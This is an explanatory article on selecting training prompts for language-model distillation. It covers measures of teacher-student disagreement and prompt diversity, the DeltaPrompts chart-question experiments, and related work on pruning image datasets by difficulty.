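# Disagreement and diversity in choosing prompts for distillation

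## What distillation is, and how disagreement and diversity are measured

Distillation trains a machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger model, the teacher. Among language models the student is usually smaller, and developers distil because a small model that has learned much of a large one's skill costs far less to run. The student is trained on a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems, questions about a chart or requests for code. It already answers many of these as the teacher would, so training on them seems to waste time. A developer can run both models on the full collection of prompts, called the prompt pool, and apply a disagreement filter, which discards every prompt on which their outputs match.

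Prompts on which two models disagree may come mostly from a few subjects, and a student trained only on those prompts may do badly on other subjects. Checking for this requires measuring both disagreement and diversity. Researchers measure each in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same prompts.

### Who writes the responses

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) starts from ordinary supervised learning, in which each training example has one correct label. For an image classifier, that label might be "cat". A teacher model might assign 80% probability to cat and 15% to lynx, and the student can also learn from those proportions. A language model makes this kind of prediction at every step. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary,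 picks one, and repeats. Distilling a language model therefore means training the student to match the teacher's next-token distributions at a great many positions.

Either the teacher or the student can write the text in which those positions occur. When supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is used for distillation, the teacher writes a response to each prompt and the student learns to reproduce it token by token. This requires only the teacher's text, but the student practises only in situations the teacher got into, so its training doesn't cover what to do after a mistake the teacher never makes. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student writes the response and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares SFT to watching a grandmaster play chess, and OPD to having a teacher grade each of one's own moves from "blunder" to "brilliant".

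*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) describes off-policy distillation and OPD with one formula. T(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v at some position in a response, and S(v) is the student's probability for the same token at that position, both given the prompt and the response so far. The training loss is the average of a distance D between S and T over prompts, responses to each prompt, and positions in each response. The teacher writes the responses in off-policy distillation, and the student writes them in OPD.

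For the distance D, researchers mostly use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so it comes in two versions, each a sum over every token v in the vocabulary:

- forward KL = Σ T(v) · log [ T(v) / S(v) ]
- reverse KL = Σ S(v) · log [ S(v) / T(v) ]

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability. It is large when the student gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, so minimizing it makes the student spread its probability over everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability and is large when the student gives high probability to tokens the teacher rarely produces. A student can reach a fairly low reverse KL by learning one kind of response the teacher gives and ignoring the others. *Divergence controls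 entropy in distillation* (2026) supports this, reporting that forward KL raised the student's entropy (how spread out its predictions are) and reverse KL lowered it for every teacher tested.

SFT fits into the same scheme. Song and Zheng show that training the student to predict the teacher's tokens amounts to minimising forward KL, apart from a constant that the student cannot affect. OPD usually uses reverse KL. These pairings are only conventional, and Piskorz and colleagues tested every combination of response writer and KL direction by distilling Llama teachers of 8 billion parameters into students of 1 billion. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the responses and 73% when the teacher did. The direction of the KL mattered more. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% with forward KL in all settings, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL, depending heavily on the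 learning rate. Experiments on the choice of prompts differ in both who writes the responses and the direction of the KL, which makes their results harder to compare.

### Why a prompt on which the models match teaches little

Training changes a model's parameters by following a gradient, which gives the direction and size of each change. Piskorz and colleagues derive the gradient for both versions of KL in terms of the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. With forward KL, the gradient for the score of token v is S(v) − T(v). With reverse KL, it is S(v) · [ log ( S(v) / T(v) ) − R ], where R is the reverse KL at that position.

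Suppose that three tokens could come next. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The forward-KL gradient is then −0.2, +0.2 and 0. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the first token's score, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. In this example, reverse KL gives nearly the same values, −0.22, +0.23 and −0.01. If the student's probabilities equaled the teacher's, every term would be zero under either formula, and the student would learn nothing from that position.

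SFT on a single written response is slightly different because the student trains on the one token the teacher picked at each position, not on the teacher's probabilities. Individual updates are therefore noisy and not zero even when the two models match perfectly, but they cancel on average over the responses the teacher might have written.

This argument holds when the models match token by token. Two models can also reach the same final answer through different steps. Their token probabilities then differ, and OPD can still correct those differences. Agreement on tokens is therefore a stronger claim than agreement on final answers.

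A large disagreement also doesn't guarantee that the student will learn much. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran OPD for 200 updates on seven pairs of student and teacher, in mathematics and in code. In two pairs, the teacher was the student itself after further reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the loss fell by 96.2% on average. In the other five, the teacher had more parameters than the student, and the loss fell by only 25.1% before stalling with much of the mismatch remaining. In the runs with larger teachers that the team examined closely, the gradient's estimated strength relative to the remaining loss dropped about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss was left. The estimate comes from noisy training logs, and the cause of the weakening is still unknown.

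One possible explanation concerns which tokens the teacher favors. In *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate positions where the teacher favors another of the student's top candidates from positions where it favors tokens to which the student gives little probability. They found that this distinction predicted improvement better than the raw KL. A filter that ranks prompts by the size of the disagreement ignores this distinction.

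### Three ways to measure disagreement

The measure closest to what a user would notice compares final answers. In *DeltaPrompts*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) draw 16 responses to a prompt from the student and 16 from the teacher, and extract the final answers. Another language model then groups answers that mean the same thing. This gives each model a distribution of answers, and the answer divergence is the reverse KL between the two distributions. If the teacher answers A 14 times and B twice, while the student gives each answer eight times, the answer divergence is about 0.41. A prompt with an answer divergence of zero is called a zero-delta prompt.

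Comparing answers ignores differences of phrasing, which would otherwise dominate the comparison. But 16 responses are a small sample and can miss small gaps. A student that gets a problem wrong 3% of the time still has about a 61% chance of answering correctly all 16 times. If the teacher is always right, that prompt will usually count as zero-delta despite the gap.

Token probabilities give a finer measure. In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have the student write 16 responses to each prompt and the teacher score the same tokens. For each token, they subtract the log of the teacher's probability from the log of the student's, and clip the difference to between −10 and 10 so that one extreme token cannot dominate. They average over the tokens in each response and then over the 16 responses, so that long responses don't count more than short ones. This average estimates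 the reverse KL that OPD minimises. It reflects differences in style and reasoning as well as in the answer, which may or may not be desirable.

Open-ended requests, such as drafting a letter, may have no final answer to extract, and a developer who uses a commercial teacher may not see its probabilities. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023) faced both limits in *Lion*, which used ChatGPT as the teacher. They had ChatGPT score the teacher's and the student's responses for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Language models that judge a pair of texts tend to favour one position, so they ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and averaged the scores. A prompt counted as "hard" if the teacher's score exceeded the student's by at least 1.0. Unlike a plain test of whether two answers differ, this measure depends on which model did better, so a prompt on which the student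 outscored the teacher went into the "easy" group.

### Disagreement is not difficulty

Disagreement and difficulty are easily confused. Jiang and colleagues use the word "hard", but they measured a gap between two models. Difficulty is how often a model fails, and a prompt can be difficult for both models without producing any gap between them.

| | Teacher solves the prompt | Teacher fails |
|---|---|---|
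| Student solves the prompt | Easy for both; the answers agree | The answers disagree, and the teacher is the wrong one to follow |
| Student fails | The answers disagree; hard for the student only | Hard for both; the answers agree if the models make the same mistake |

Distillation is mainly meant for problems that the teacher solves and the student fails (the bottom left cell). A disagreement filter on final answers keeps these, but it also keeps problems that only the student solves (top right) and problems that both get wrong with different answers (part of the bottom right). Filtering for prompts the student fails keeps the whole bottom row, including problems that the teacher cannot solve either.

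Definitions of difficulty differ too. Wang, Lyu and colleagues use the student's success rate over eight attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?*, let the teacher and student each try a problem 16 times and average their success rates. They call a problem easy if the average is above 0.9 and hard if it is below 0.1. Both models nearly always fail a hard problem, but their answers may or may not match. It is even harder to infer disagreement from a score in the middle of the scale. A score of 0.5 could mean that the teacher always solves the problem and the student never does, so their answers never match, or that each solves it half the time, in which case their answers may have the same distribution.

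### Diversity and coverage

Measuring how varied a set of prompts is requires a way to measure how similar two prompts are. This is usually done with text embeddings. A model converts each prompt into a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. A clustering method such as k-means can then sort the points into a chosen number of groups, each around its own centre. Which prompts count as similar depends on the embedding model. For example, two questions about the same bar chart may be close together even though one asks for a colour and the other for a rate of growth.

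*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) splits diversity into three components, using a scheme also found in economics and ecology. Variety is the number of categories present, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. The paper tests 21 embedding-based measures of diversity, each on series of data sets in which only one component changes. Graph entropy did best overall. The most popular measure, the average distance between pairs of items, did worse than several alternatives on all three components. Since different measures can give substantially different results on the same data, a claim that one set of prompts is "more diverse" than another should name the measure used.

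Jung and colleagues measured the diversity of their prompts with a version of the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology. Ecologists had long faced the problem that a forest with ten species, one of which makes up nearly all the trees, is hardly more diverse than a plantation. Their answer starts from the Shannon entropy of the species' shares p₁, p₂ and so on:

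H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

The exponential of H is the effective number of species. Ten equally common species have an entropy of log 10, so their effective number is 10. The number falls as the shares become less even, and it reaches 1 when only one species is left.

This formula requires the items to be sorted into species already, and it treats any two species as equally different. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) gives these two limits as the reason for using a score based on similarity instead. The Vendi score for n prompts is calculated from an n-by-n matrix of their pairwise similarities, where each prompt's similarity to itself is 1, and the whole matrix is divided by n. Each eigenvalue of the resulting matrix measures how much of the set lies along one of its independent directions. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can replace the species' shares in the formula,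 and the Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy.

For two prompts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 when the prompts are completely dissimilar (s = 0), about 1.75 when s = 0.5, and 1 when they are identical (s = 1). For a set of any size, the score cannot exceed the number of prompts, so comparing scores can be misleading when sets differ in size.

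The Vendi score is computed only from the set being scored. Friedman and Dieng contrast it with measures that compare a set with a reference. Coverage is a measure of this second kind, since it describes how well a selected set represents the full pool. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) measure coverage by sorting the embeddings of the full data into clusters with k-means. They then compare P, the share of the full data in each cluster, with Q, the share of the selected set in each cluster, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is the average of the KL divergences from P to M and from Q to M, where M is the average of P and Q. A low divergence means good coverage. It is 0 when the selected set has the same proportions as the pool, and about 0.69 when the two have no cluster in common. Because the result depends on the number of clusters, they average it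 over many such numbers.

### What a filter does to the mix of topics

A disagreement filter changes the mix of topics when the models disagree more often on some topics than on others. If topic i makes up a share pᵢ of the pool and the models disagree on a fraction dᵢ of its prompts, its share after filtering is pᵢdᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼdⱼ. When the disagreement rate is the same for every topic, the rates cancel and the mix stays the same.

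Suppose a pool has ten topics with 100 prompts each, and the models disagree on 60% of the prompts in each of two topics and 5% in each of the other eight. The filter keeps 60 prompts from each of the first two topics and 5 from each of the others, for a total of 160. The first two topics made up a fifth of the pool but make up three quarters of the training set. All ten topics are still present, so variety in Su and colleagues' sense is unchanged, but balance is much lower, and the effective number of topics falls from 10 to about 5.

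If the pool is lopsided, filtering for disagreement can instead increase diversity. Suppose one topic has 900 prompts and nine others have 10 each, and the models disagree on 2% of the prompts in the large topic and 50% in the small ones. This might happen if the student has already trained on many questions from the large topic. The filter keeps 18 prompts from the large topic and 5 from each small one, 63 in all, and the effective number of topics rises from about 1.7 to about 8.7.

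| | Prompts before | Prompts after | Effective topics before | Effective topics after | Divergence from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pool | 1,000 | 160 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| Lopsided pool | 990 | 63 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 0.22 |

The last column shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence, with the ten topics as the clusters. Coverage of the pool gets worse in both cases, and more so where diversity rises fivefold. Whether that is a loss depends on the questions the student will face later. If their topics occur in the same proportions as in the pool, the filter has made the training set less representative of them. But the filter may have corrected an imbalance if the pool was lopsided only because some kinds of question are easy to collect.

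These sums treat all prompts within a topic as interchangeable and all topics as completely different from each other. Under those two assumptions, a theorem of Friedman and Dieng's implies that the effective number of topics is exactly the Vendi score. When prompts within a topic vary, the same theorem implies that the Vendi score is the effective number of topics multiplied by an average of the diversity within each topic. A filter can therefore also make a set less diverse by keeping only one kind of problem from every topic, which a count by topic would not show.

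A filter cannot add topics that the pool lacks, but it can make the distribution of prompts across existing topics more or less even. Its effect depends on where a given student falls short of a given teacher, so one has to measure it. Jung and colleagues did this for chart and document questions and found that keeping only the prompts with non-zero answer divergence cut diversity by up to 29.4%.

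## Chart and document questions: what a disagreement filter removed

Jung, Kim and colleagues worked with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their student was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (8 billion parameters) and their teacher was Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking (235 billion). Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. The prompt pool held about 139,000 questions from four public data sets: ChartQA (charts), InfoVQA (infographics), and arXivQA and SciVQA (figures from scientific papers). The team measured answer divergence on this pool, looked at which prompts a disagreement filter would keep, and tested whether training on those prompts improved the student more than training on the others.

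### From 32 responses to one number

The measurement took about 4.4 million responses, 16 from each model to every prompt, so half came from the very large teacher. The team told both models to end with a line stating the final answer, so that a simple program could extract it. A third model, Qwen3-32B, judged which answers were equivalent and grouped them. The team told it not to solve the question or check whether the answers were correct, so the procedure needs no answer key.

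The reverse KL between the two answer distributions is infinite if the student gives an answer that the teacher never gave, because the formula divides by the teacher's share for that answer, which is zero. When the two models' answers do not fully overlap, the team uses Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary response to every answer group for both models before computing the shares.

Suppose a question asks in how many years sales rose. The teacher answers 7 all 16 times, while the student answers 7 ten times and 8 six times. After smoothing, the teacher's counts are 17 and 1 out of 18, and the student's are 11 and 7 out of 18. The answer divergence is

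(11/18) · log (11/17) + (7/18) · log (7/1) ≈ −0.27 + 0.76 = 0.49

Smoothing also affects which prompts score highest. If the teacher always gives one answer and the student always gives another, the divergence is about 2.52. If the student gives 16 different answers, none of them the teacher's, the divergence is about 0.59. A filter that checks only whether the divergence is zero treats these two prompts the same, but ranking prompts by divergence would favour the one where the student always makes the same mistake.

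Comparing tokens would avoid the need for a judge, but tests in *DiffGate* (2026) suggest that token-level disagreement is a weak sign of error. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student, the teacher's average disagreement was almost the same for correct and incorrect mathematics responses. Total disagreement over a response looked more informative, but the total grows with length, and length alone already predicts correctness. The largest disagreements were often over ordinary words. Comparing only final answers avoids most of the effect of length and ordinary wording.

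### How much of the pool was zero-delta

Of the 139,000 prompts, 69% were zero-delta. The proportion ranged from 61% to 77% across the four data sets, so no single data set accounted for the overall figure. A disagreement filter would keep about 43,000 prompts.

The figure depends on this pair of models as well as on the prompts. Qwen's developers write in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) that they built their lightweight models by "Strong-to-Weak Distillation", so the student had probably already learned from a larger model in the same family. A less closely related pair might disagree more often, or on different questions. The *DeltaPrompts* team later wrote 200,000 new prompts, all with non-zero divergence for the Qwen models, but 23% of them were zero-delta for a teacher and student from another family, GLM.

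A measured delta of zero is also only an estimate, since 16 responses can miss small gaps. If the teacher always gives one answer and the student departs from it 5% of the time, the prompt will count as zero-delta 44% of the time. Each such gap offers little to learn, but a student that fails 5% of the time on 10,000 questions of one kind gives as many wrong answers as one that fails half the time on 1,000.

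The estimate can also err the other way. Taken strictly, the estimated divergence is zero only if the two models' counts match exactly. Suppose both models give each of two answers half the time. Their true distributions are identical, but 16 responses from each will produce the same counts only 14% of the time. The filter would usually keep this prompt even though the student has nothing to gain from copying the teacher's answers. Mistakes by the judge can have the same effect, since a single misfiled response can turn a zero into a positive number. The worked example in the judge's instructions makes this kind of mistake by leaving a response of 484 out of the group for that answer and putting a blank response in its place.

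The filter therefore removes mostly prompts that both models answer the same way every time. It keeps a mixture of prompts that show a real gap between the models and prompts that both models answer inconsistently.

### Why the remaining prompts were less varied

To compare diversity fairly, the team scored 10,000 random prompts from each set with an embedding-based version of the Vendi score. In one comparison, filtering reduced the effective number of prompts from 141.67 to 108.19, a fall of 24%. The largest fall was 29.4%. The zero-delta prompts were the most diverse set the team compared, so the filter discarded the more varied part of the pool.

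Both scores are far below 10,000 because questions about charts resemble one another, and the relative change is more informative than the scores themselves. The embedding model takes only text as input, so two questions with the same wording count as identical even if they refer to different charts.

The team's explanation is that the student fails in a few systematic ways. Two examples come from problems the team wrote later. On a plot of cumulative distributions, the student read the 10th percentile of one curve as 8.5 when it was 12.2. Asked for the colour of the lettering on a red shopping cart, it answered from memory of a supermarket chain's carts rather than from the picture. A student that cannot read percentiles off a curve will fail most questions that require it, so a disagreement filter will collect those questions.

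Much of the narrowing probably took place within the four data sets, as the team's explanation implies, rather than through a change in their proportions. The filter kept between 23% and 39% of the prompts in each. If the data sets were equally large and their rates spread evenly over that range, the effective number of data sets would fall only from 4 to about 3.9, far too little to explain a drop of 24% or more. Changed proportions could explain more of the drop if one data set dominated the pool. The team's explanation still has a gap, because the score measures wording, and questions that call for the same skill need not be worded alike.

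### Balanced sampling

The team wanted to know whether prompts with non-zero divergence teach the student more. Comparing the sets as they stood would have mixed two differences, since the non-zero prompts were also less diverse. To remove the second difference, the team used a method of balanced sampling from Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*. To select N prompts, the algorithm in *Prismatic Synthesis* works as follows:

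1. Convert every prompt to an embedding and sort the embeddings into k clusters with k-means.
2. Pick one cluster at random. Each has the same chance, whatever its size.
3. Draw N/k prompts at random from that cluster and add them to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set holds N prompts.

The algorithm picks clusters at random, and a small cluster is as likely to be picked as a large one until its prompts run out. An ordinary random sample would take most of its prompts from the largest clusters. Because the picks are random, some clusters get picked several times and others not at all. Jung, Han and colleagues wanted this randomness because they needed many different sets at various levels of diversity, rather than the single most diverse one.

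Small clusters limit how large a balanced set can be. Take a pool of 1,000 prompts in five clusters of 600, 250, 100, 40 and 10, and suppose that the draws come out as evenly as the clusters allow:

| Prompts selected | Taken from each cluster | Effective number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 10 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 175, 175, 100, 40, 10 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 600, 250, 100, 40, 10 | 2.9 |

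Because of this limit, *DeltaPrompts* could use only about 10,000 balanced prompts, less than a quarter of those that passed the filter and about 7% of the original pool. The shortage was one reason to write new prompts instead of selecting from old ones.

### The comparison at equal diversity

The team made three kinds of training set: prompts with non-zero divergence, zero-delta prompts, and random prompts drawn without regard to divergence. It adjusted the number of clusters until the diversity of all three agreed to within 1%, then distilled the student on sets of 500 to 10,000 prompts. The student kept improving as the set of non-zero prompts grew, but its improvement levelled off with zero-delta or random prompts.

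Zero-delta prompts soon stopped helping, which is not surprising. Random prompts also levelled off, which is more informative. If 31% of the pool has non-zero divergence, a random set of 10,000 should contain roughly 3,100 such prompts. If the zero-delta prompts merely had no effect, the student should learn about as much from this set as from 3,100 non-zero prompts alone, so it would improve more slowly but would not be expected to stop. The levelling-off suggests that zero-delta prompts can interfere with learning. This fits a separate run, in which adding 10,000 zero-delta prompts to 10,000 of the team's newly written ones lowered the student's accuracy. One possible reason is that the models still differ in their reasoning on zero-delta prompts, so training keeps changing the student in ways that do not improve its answers.

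The experiment is good evidence that, at equal diversity, this student gained more from prompts on which it differed from its teacher, but it does not separate disagreement from difficulty. Questions that the student always gets right will usually be zero-delta, so the non-zero set was probably harder as well. Separating the two would require questions that are equally hard for the student but on which it agrees with the teacher.

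Matching diversity to within 1% is also a weaker control than it sounds, because two sets can have the same effective number of prompts and still cover different subjects. Balancing made the non-zero set more varied, but it may not have restored the kinds of question that the filter removed.

### Whether the lost diversity does harm

*DeltaPrompts* reports how much diversity the filter removed, but it doesn't report the accuracy of a student trained on the filtered prompts before balancing, so it doesn't show how the lost diversity affected the student. A direct test would train one student on 10,000 filtered prompts without balancing them and another on 10,000 balanced ones. A developer would also want to know whether 10,000 balanced prompts work better than all 43,000 unbalanced ones, since those are the options after filtering.

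Jung, Han and colleagues provide indirect evidence from text-only mathematics problems. They had a large model write 1.5 million problems with solutions, drew training sets of varying diversity from this pool, and trained a small Llama model on each set by SFT. They tested these students on seven benchmarks unlike the problems used to seed the pool. Among sets of 100,000 problems, the rank correlation between accuracy and the Vendi score, an embedding-based measure of diversity, was 0.754 (1 would mean identical rankings). At equal size, less diverse sets thus tended to produce students that generalised worse.

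In their experiments, a diverse set of 10,000 problems often beat a less diverse set of 100,000 on the unfamiliar benchmarks. On test problems similar to the training data, size mattered more, and diversity beyond a moderate level did not always help. If the same holds for charts, discarding three quarters of the filtered prompts to balance the set might improve the student on other kinds of task but make it somewhat less accurate on chart questions. The comparison is loose, because none of their sets came from a disagreement filter and their students learned from written solutions.

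There is also reason to doubt that an embedding-based score captures the diversity that matters. Jung, Han and colleagues built two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems to test this. For the first, a model wrote variations on 10,000 seed problems but used only 100 personas (short descriptions of people, which influence a problem's theme). For the second, it used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The first set has many kinds of reasoning and few themes, and the second has the reverse. These are the results for samples of 10,000 problems, with accuracy given as a percentage of what the same student reached after training on the whole pool:

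| | Embedding-based Vendi score | Relative accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Many seed problems, few personas | 22.0 | 54.8% |
| Few seed problems, many personas | 24.5 | 38.2% |

The set with the lower diversity score produced a much better student. The embeddings had captured themes and wording. For example, the nearest neighbour by embedding to a problem about Pokémon cards was another Pokémon card problem that required different steps. When the team compared problems by the gradients they produce in a small model, the nearest neighbour was a problem about lemons with a very similar solution. A Vendi score based on gradients ranked the two sets correctly, and its correlation with accuracy on the unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.899.

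The fall of 24% to 29% on chart questions was measured with embeddings. It could reflect a loss of themes and phrasings that the student did not need, or it could understate a loss of kinds of reasoning. The *DeltaPrompts* team did not report a gradient-based score, which would help distinguish these possibilities. Its closest experiment to training on a filtered set without rebalancing used the GLM models. The student improved on every benchmark after training on the 154,000 new prompts that passed the filter, but the team did not train it on all 200,000 for comparison, so the gain does not show whether filtering helped or hurt.

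## Image classifiers trained on the hardest examples

Image-classification researchers have often run a test much like the one missing from *DeltaPrompts*. They rank labelled images by difficulty, train a classifier on only the hardest ones, and compare it with a classifier trained on a random sample of the same size. They call this data pruning or coreset selection, and the share of images they discard is the pruning rate. People usually supply the labels, so there is no teacher model to disagree with, but the theory of hard-only selection and the best evidence of how it fails both come from this field.

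### One perceptron teaching another

A neural network's error usually falls as a power of the amount of training data, so later improvements require much more data. Going from 3% error to 2% might take ten times as much. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked whether choosing the examples well could make error fall faster. They worked out an answer for the perceptron, a very simple classifier that multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The weights thus define a flat boundary, and the output depends on which side of it an input falls.

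The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw P random inputs and let a teacher perceptron label them.
2. Train a student perceptron, the probe, on these examples for a short time.
3. Compute the margin of each example, m = y · (J · x), where x is the input, y the teacher's label and J the probe's weights.
4. Keep the fraction f of examples with the smallest margins, and train a new student on them to completion.

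An example far from the probe's boundary, on the correct side, has a large margin and counts as easy. A margin near zero means the example lies close to the boundary. A negative margin means the probe disagrees with the teacher, so the examples a disagreement filter would keep are at the hard end of this ranking.

The new student's error depends on the number of examples per weight (P/N), the fraction kept, and the angle between the probe's weights and the teacher's. When the angle is zero, the ranking is perfect, and the hardest examples give a much lower error than a random sample of the same size if data are plentiful. If data are scarce, the hardest examples do worse than a random sample and the easiest do best. Between these extremes, it is best to keep a band of medium difficulty, which moves from easy to hard as the number of kept examples grows.

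Easy examples show roughly which way the boundary faces. A student with little data still needs to learn this, and examples close to the boundary can lead it to overfit. Once the student has learned the rough direction, more easy examples add almost nothing, and only examples near the boundary can correct the remaining error. If the developer keeps a smaller fraction of the examples as the pool grows, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number kept. If the fraction stays fixed, the error eventually falls at the same power-law rate as without pruning.

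Mistakes in the ranking limit how much pruning can help. When the angle between probe and teacher is 10°, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further improvement. At 20°, the limit is 46%. These are fairly good probes, since a perceptron at 10° from the teacher mislabels only about 6% of inputs.

Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch from easy to hard examples when they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on different amounts of data from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

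### Class balance on ImageNet

The gains were modest on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. A network trained on the full set had the right class among its top five predictions for 90.8% of test images. Training on 80% of the images gave 90.7% when they were chosen with the best difficulty score and 89.9% when they were chosen at random.

Every difficulty score that Sorscher and colleagues tried made the class sizes more unequal, whether they discarded the easy images or the hard ones, because some classes consist almost entirely of easy images and others of hard ones. The imbalance lowered accuracy, so in their main ImageNet experiments they kept at least half the images each class would have had if every class had been cut by the same fraction. When they kept 80% of the data, for example, a class of 1,200 images kept at least 480. Results without this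 minimum, reported in an appendix, were worse.

The main ImageNet results therefore come from selecting the hardest examples first while partially balancing the classes. Prompts often have no class labels. For unlabeled data, Sorscher and colleagues suggest balancing clusters instead.

They also tested generalisation on 17 sets of distorted or restyled images. Average accuracy was 58.2% after training on all of ImageNet, 56.0% without the easiest half, and 49.8% without the hardest half, so pruning easy images did little harm in this test. But the difficulty score was an image's distance from the nearest cluster centre in an embedding space. The "hardest" images were therefore the least typical ones, and keeping them may preserve more variety than keeping the images a model gets wrong.

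### Why the hardest tenth did worse than a random tenth

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, studied much harsher pruning. One of their difficulty measures was the forgetting score, which counts how often a network gets an image wrong during training after getting it right. On CIFAR-10, training on the hardest 70% of images gave 95.4% accuracy, about the same as training on the full set. Training on the hardest 10% gave 34.0%, compared with 79.0% for a random 10%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more generally that selection by score is unsuited to keeping 30% of the data or less.

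Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor coverage. Typical images are usually easy and lie close together in dense regions of the data. Mild pruning only thins out these regions, but harsh pruning can empty them, leaving the network with no examples similar to the many test images that come from these regions.

The coverage measure uses the activations in a trained network's last convolutional layer as an embedding of each image. Each kept image is the center of a ball of radius r. If the balls contain a share p of the underlying distribution, the kept set is a "p-partial r-cover". A larger share requires a larger radius. The area under the curve of r against p equals the average distance from a new image to the nearest kept one, so a smaller area means better coverage. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence between clusters, this measure does not require the selected set to have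 the same proportions as the pool.

A theorem links coverage to error. It assumes that the network has zero loss on the kept images, and that loss and class probabilities change only gradually with distance. With high probability, the average loss on the full training set is then at most

r · (λ₁ + λ₂ · L · C) + a term that shrinks as the full set grows

Here λ₁ and λ₂ limit how fast the loss and the class probabilities can change, L is the largest possible loss, and C is the number of classes. Since this is an upper limit, a large radius allows a high loss but does not guarantee one.

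The CIFAR-10 measurements only partly support the explanation. With 90% of the images pruned, the average distance was 0.631 for the hardest images and 0.589 for random ones, which fits the explanation. But the hardest 20% had an average distance of 0.580, which is better coverage than the random 10%, and still gave an accuracy of only 62.7%, compared with 79.0% for the random 10%. Something besides distance must therefore matter. Wrong labels may be one factor, since mislabelled images tend to get high difficulty scores and make up a growing share of the set as more images are pruned.

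### Sampling evenly across difficulty

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, coverage-centric coreset selection (CCS), keeps the difficulty scores but uses them differently:

1. Discard a chosen share of the data, starting with the very hardest images.
2. Divide the remaining range of scores into 50 intervals of equal width.
3. Give each interval an equal share of the budget and draw images from it at random. If an interval has too few, take them all and divide what is left of the budget among the others.

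Suppose three intervals contain 40, 200 and 1,000 images, from hard to easy, and the budget is 300 images. CCS takes 40, 130 and 130, while a random sample would contain about 10, 48 and 242. The method resembles balanced sampling, except that it groups images by difficulty instead of content.

The table gives accuracy at a pruning rate of 90%. The second difficulty measure, area under the margin, tracks the gap during training between the probability of the correct class and that of the most probable other class.

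| | All images | Random 10% | Hardest 10%, forgetting score | Hardest 10%, area under the margin | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 79.0% | 34.0% | 28.1% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.2% | 44.8% | 15.9% | 8.8% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet | 73.5% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 9.9% | 57.4% |

Selecting images by forgetting score did as well as random selection on ImageNet, probably because it was nearly random itself. An image could be forgotten at most 45 times, so many images had the same score, and the selection broke ties at random.

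Both parts of CCS were necessary. On CIFAR-10, sampling evenly without first discarding the hardest images gave 59.4% accuracy, well below random choice. Discarding the hardest images without then sampling evenly gave 80.6%. The best share to discard was 30% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 50% on CIFAR-100, but zero on CIFAR-10 when the pruning rate was 50% or lower. Zheng and colleagues tried several values to find these, which adds to the computation the method requires.

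CCS covered the data better than hardest-first selection, but no better than random choice. At a pruning rate of 90%, its average distance was 0.592, against 0.589 for a random sample, so coverage cannot explain its lead of almost 7 points over random choice. More likely, CCS did better because it includes more moderately hard images than a random sample does, without the very hardest. Simply giving harder images a higher chance of selection did not work in the one version that Zheng and colleagues tried, which reached 77.7%.

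### D2 Pruning: spreading difficulty over a graph

CCS looks only at scores, so it may select two nearly identical images of similar difficulty. Maharana, Yadav and Bansal (2023), in *D2 Pruning*, take both difficulty and similarity into account by connecting each example to its k nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Each connection has a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the two examples are:

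w = exp(−γ · distance²)

The method first adds the scores of each example's neighbours, multiplied by the connection weights, to the example's own difficulty score. It then selects the example with the highest total. Before the next pick, it lowers each neighbour's score by the selected example's score times the connection weight. The constant γ can differ between the two stages, and a smaller value in the second stage penalises neighbours more heavily.

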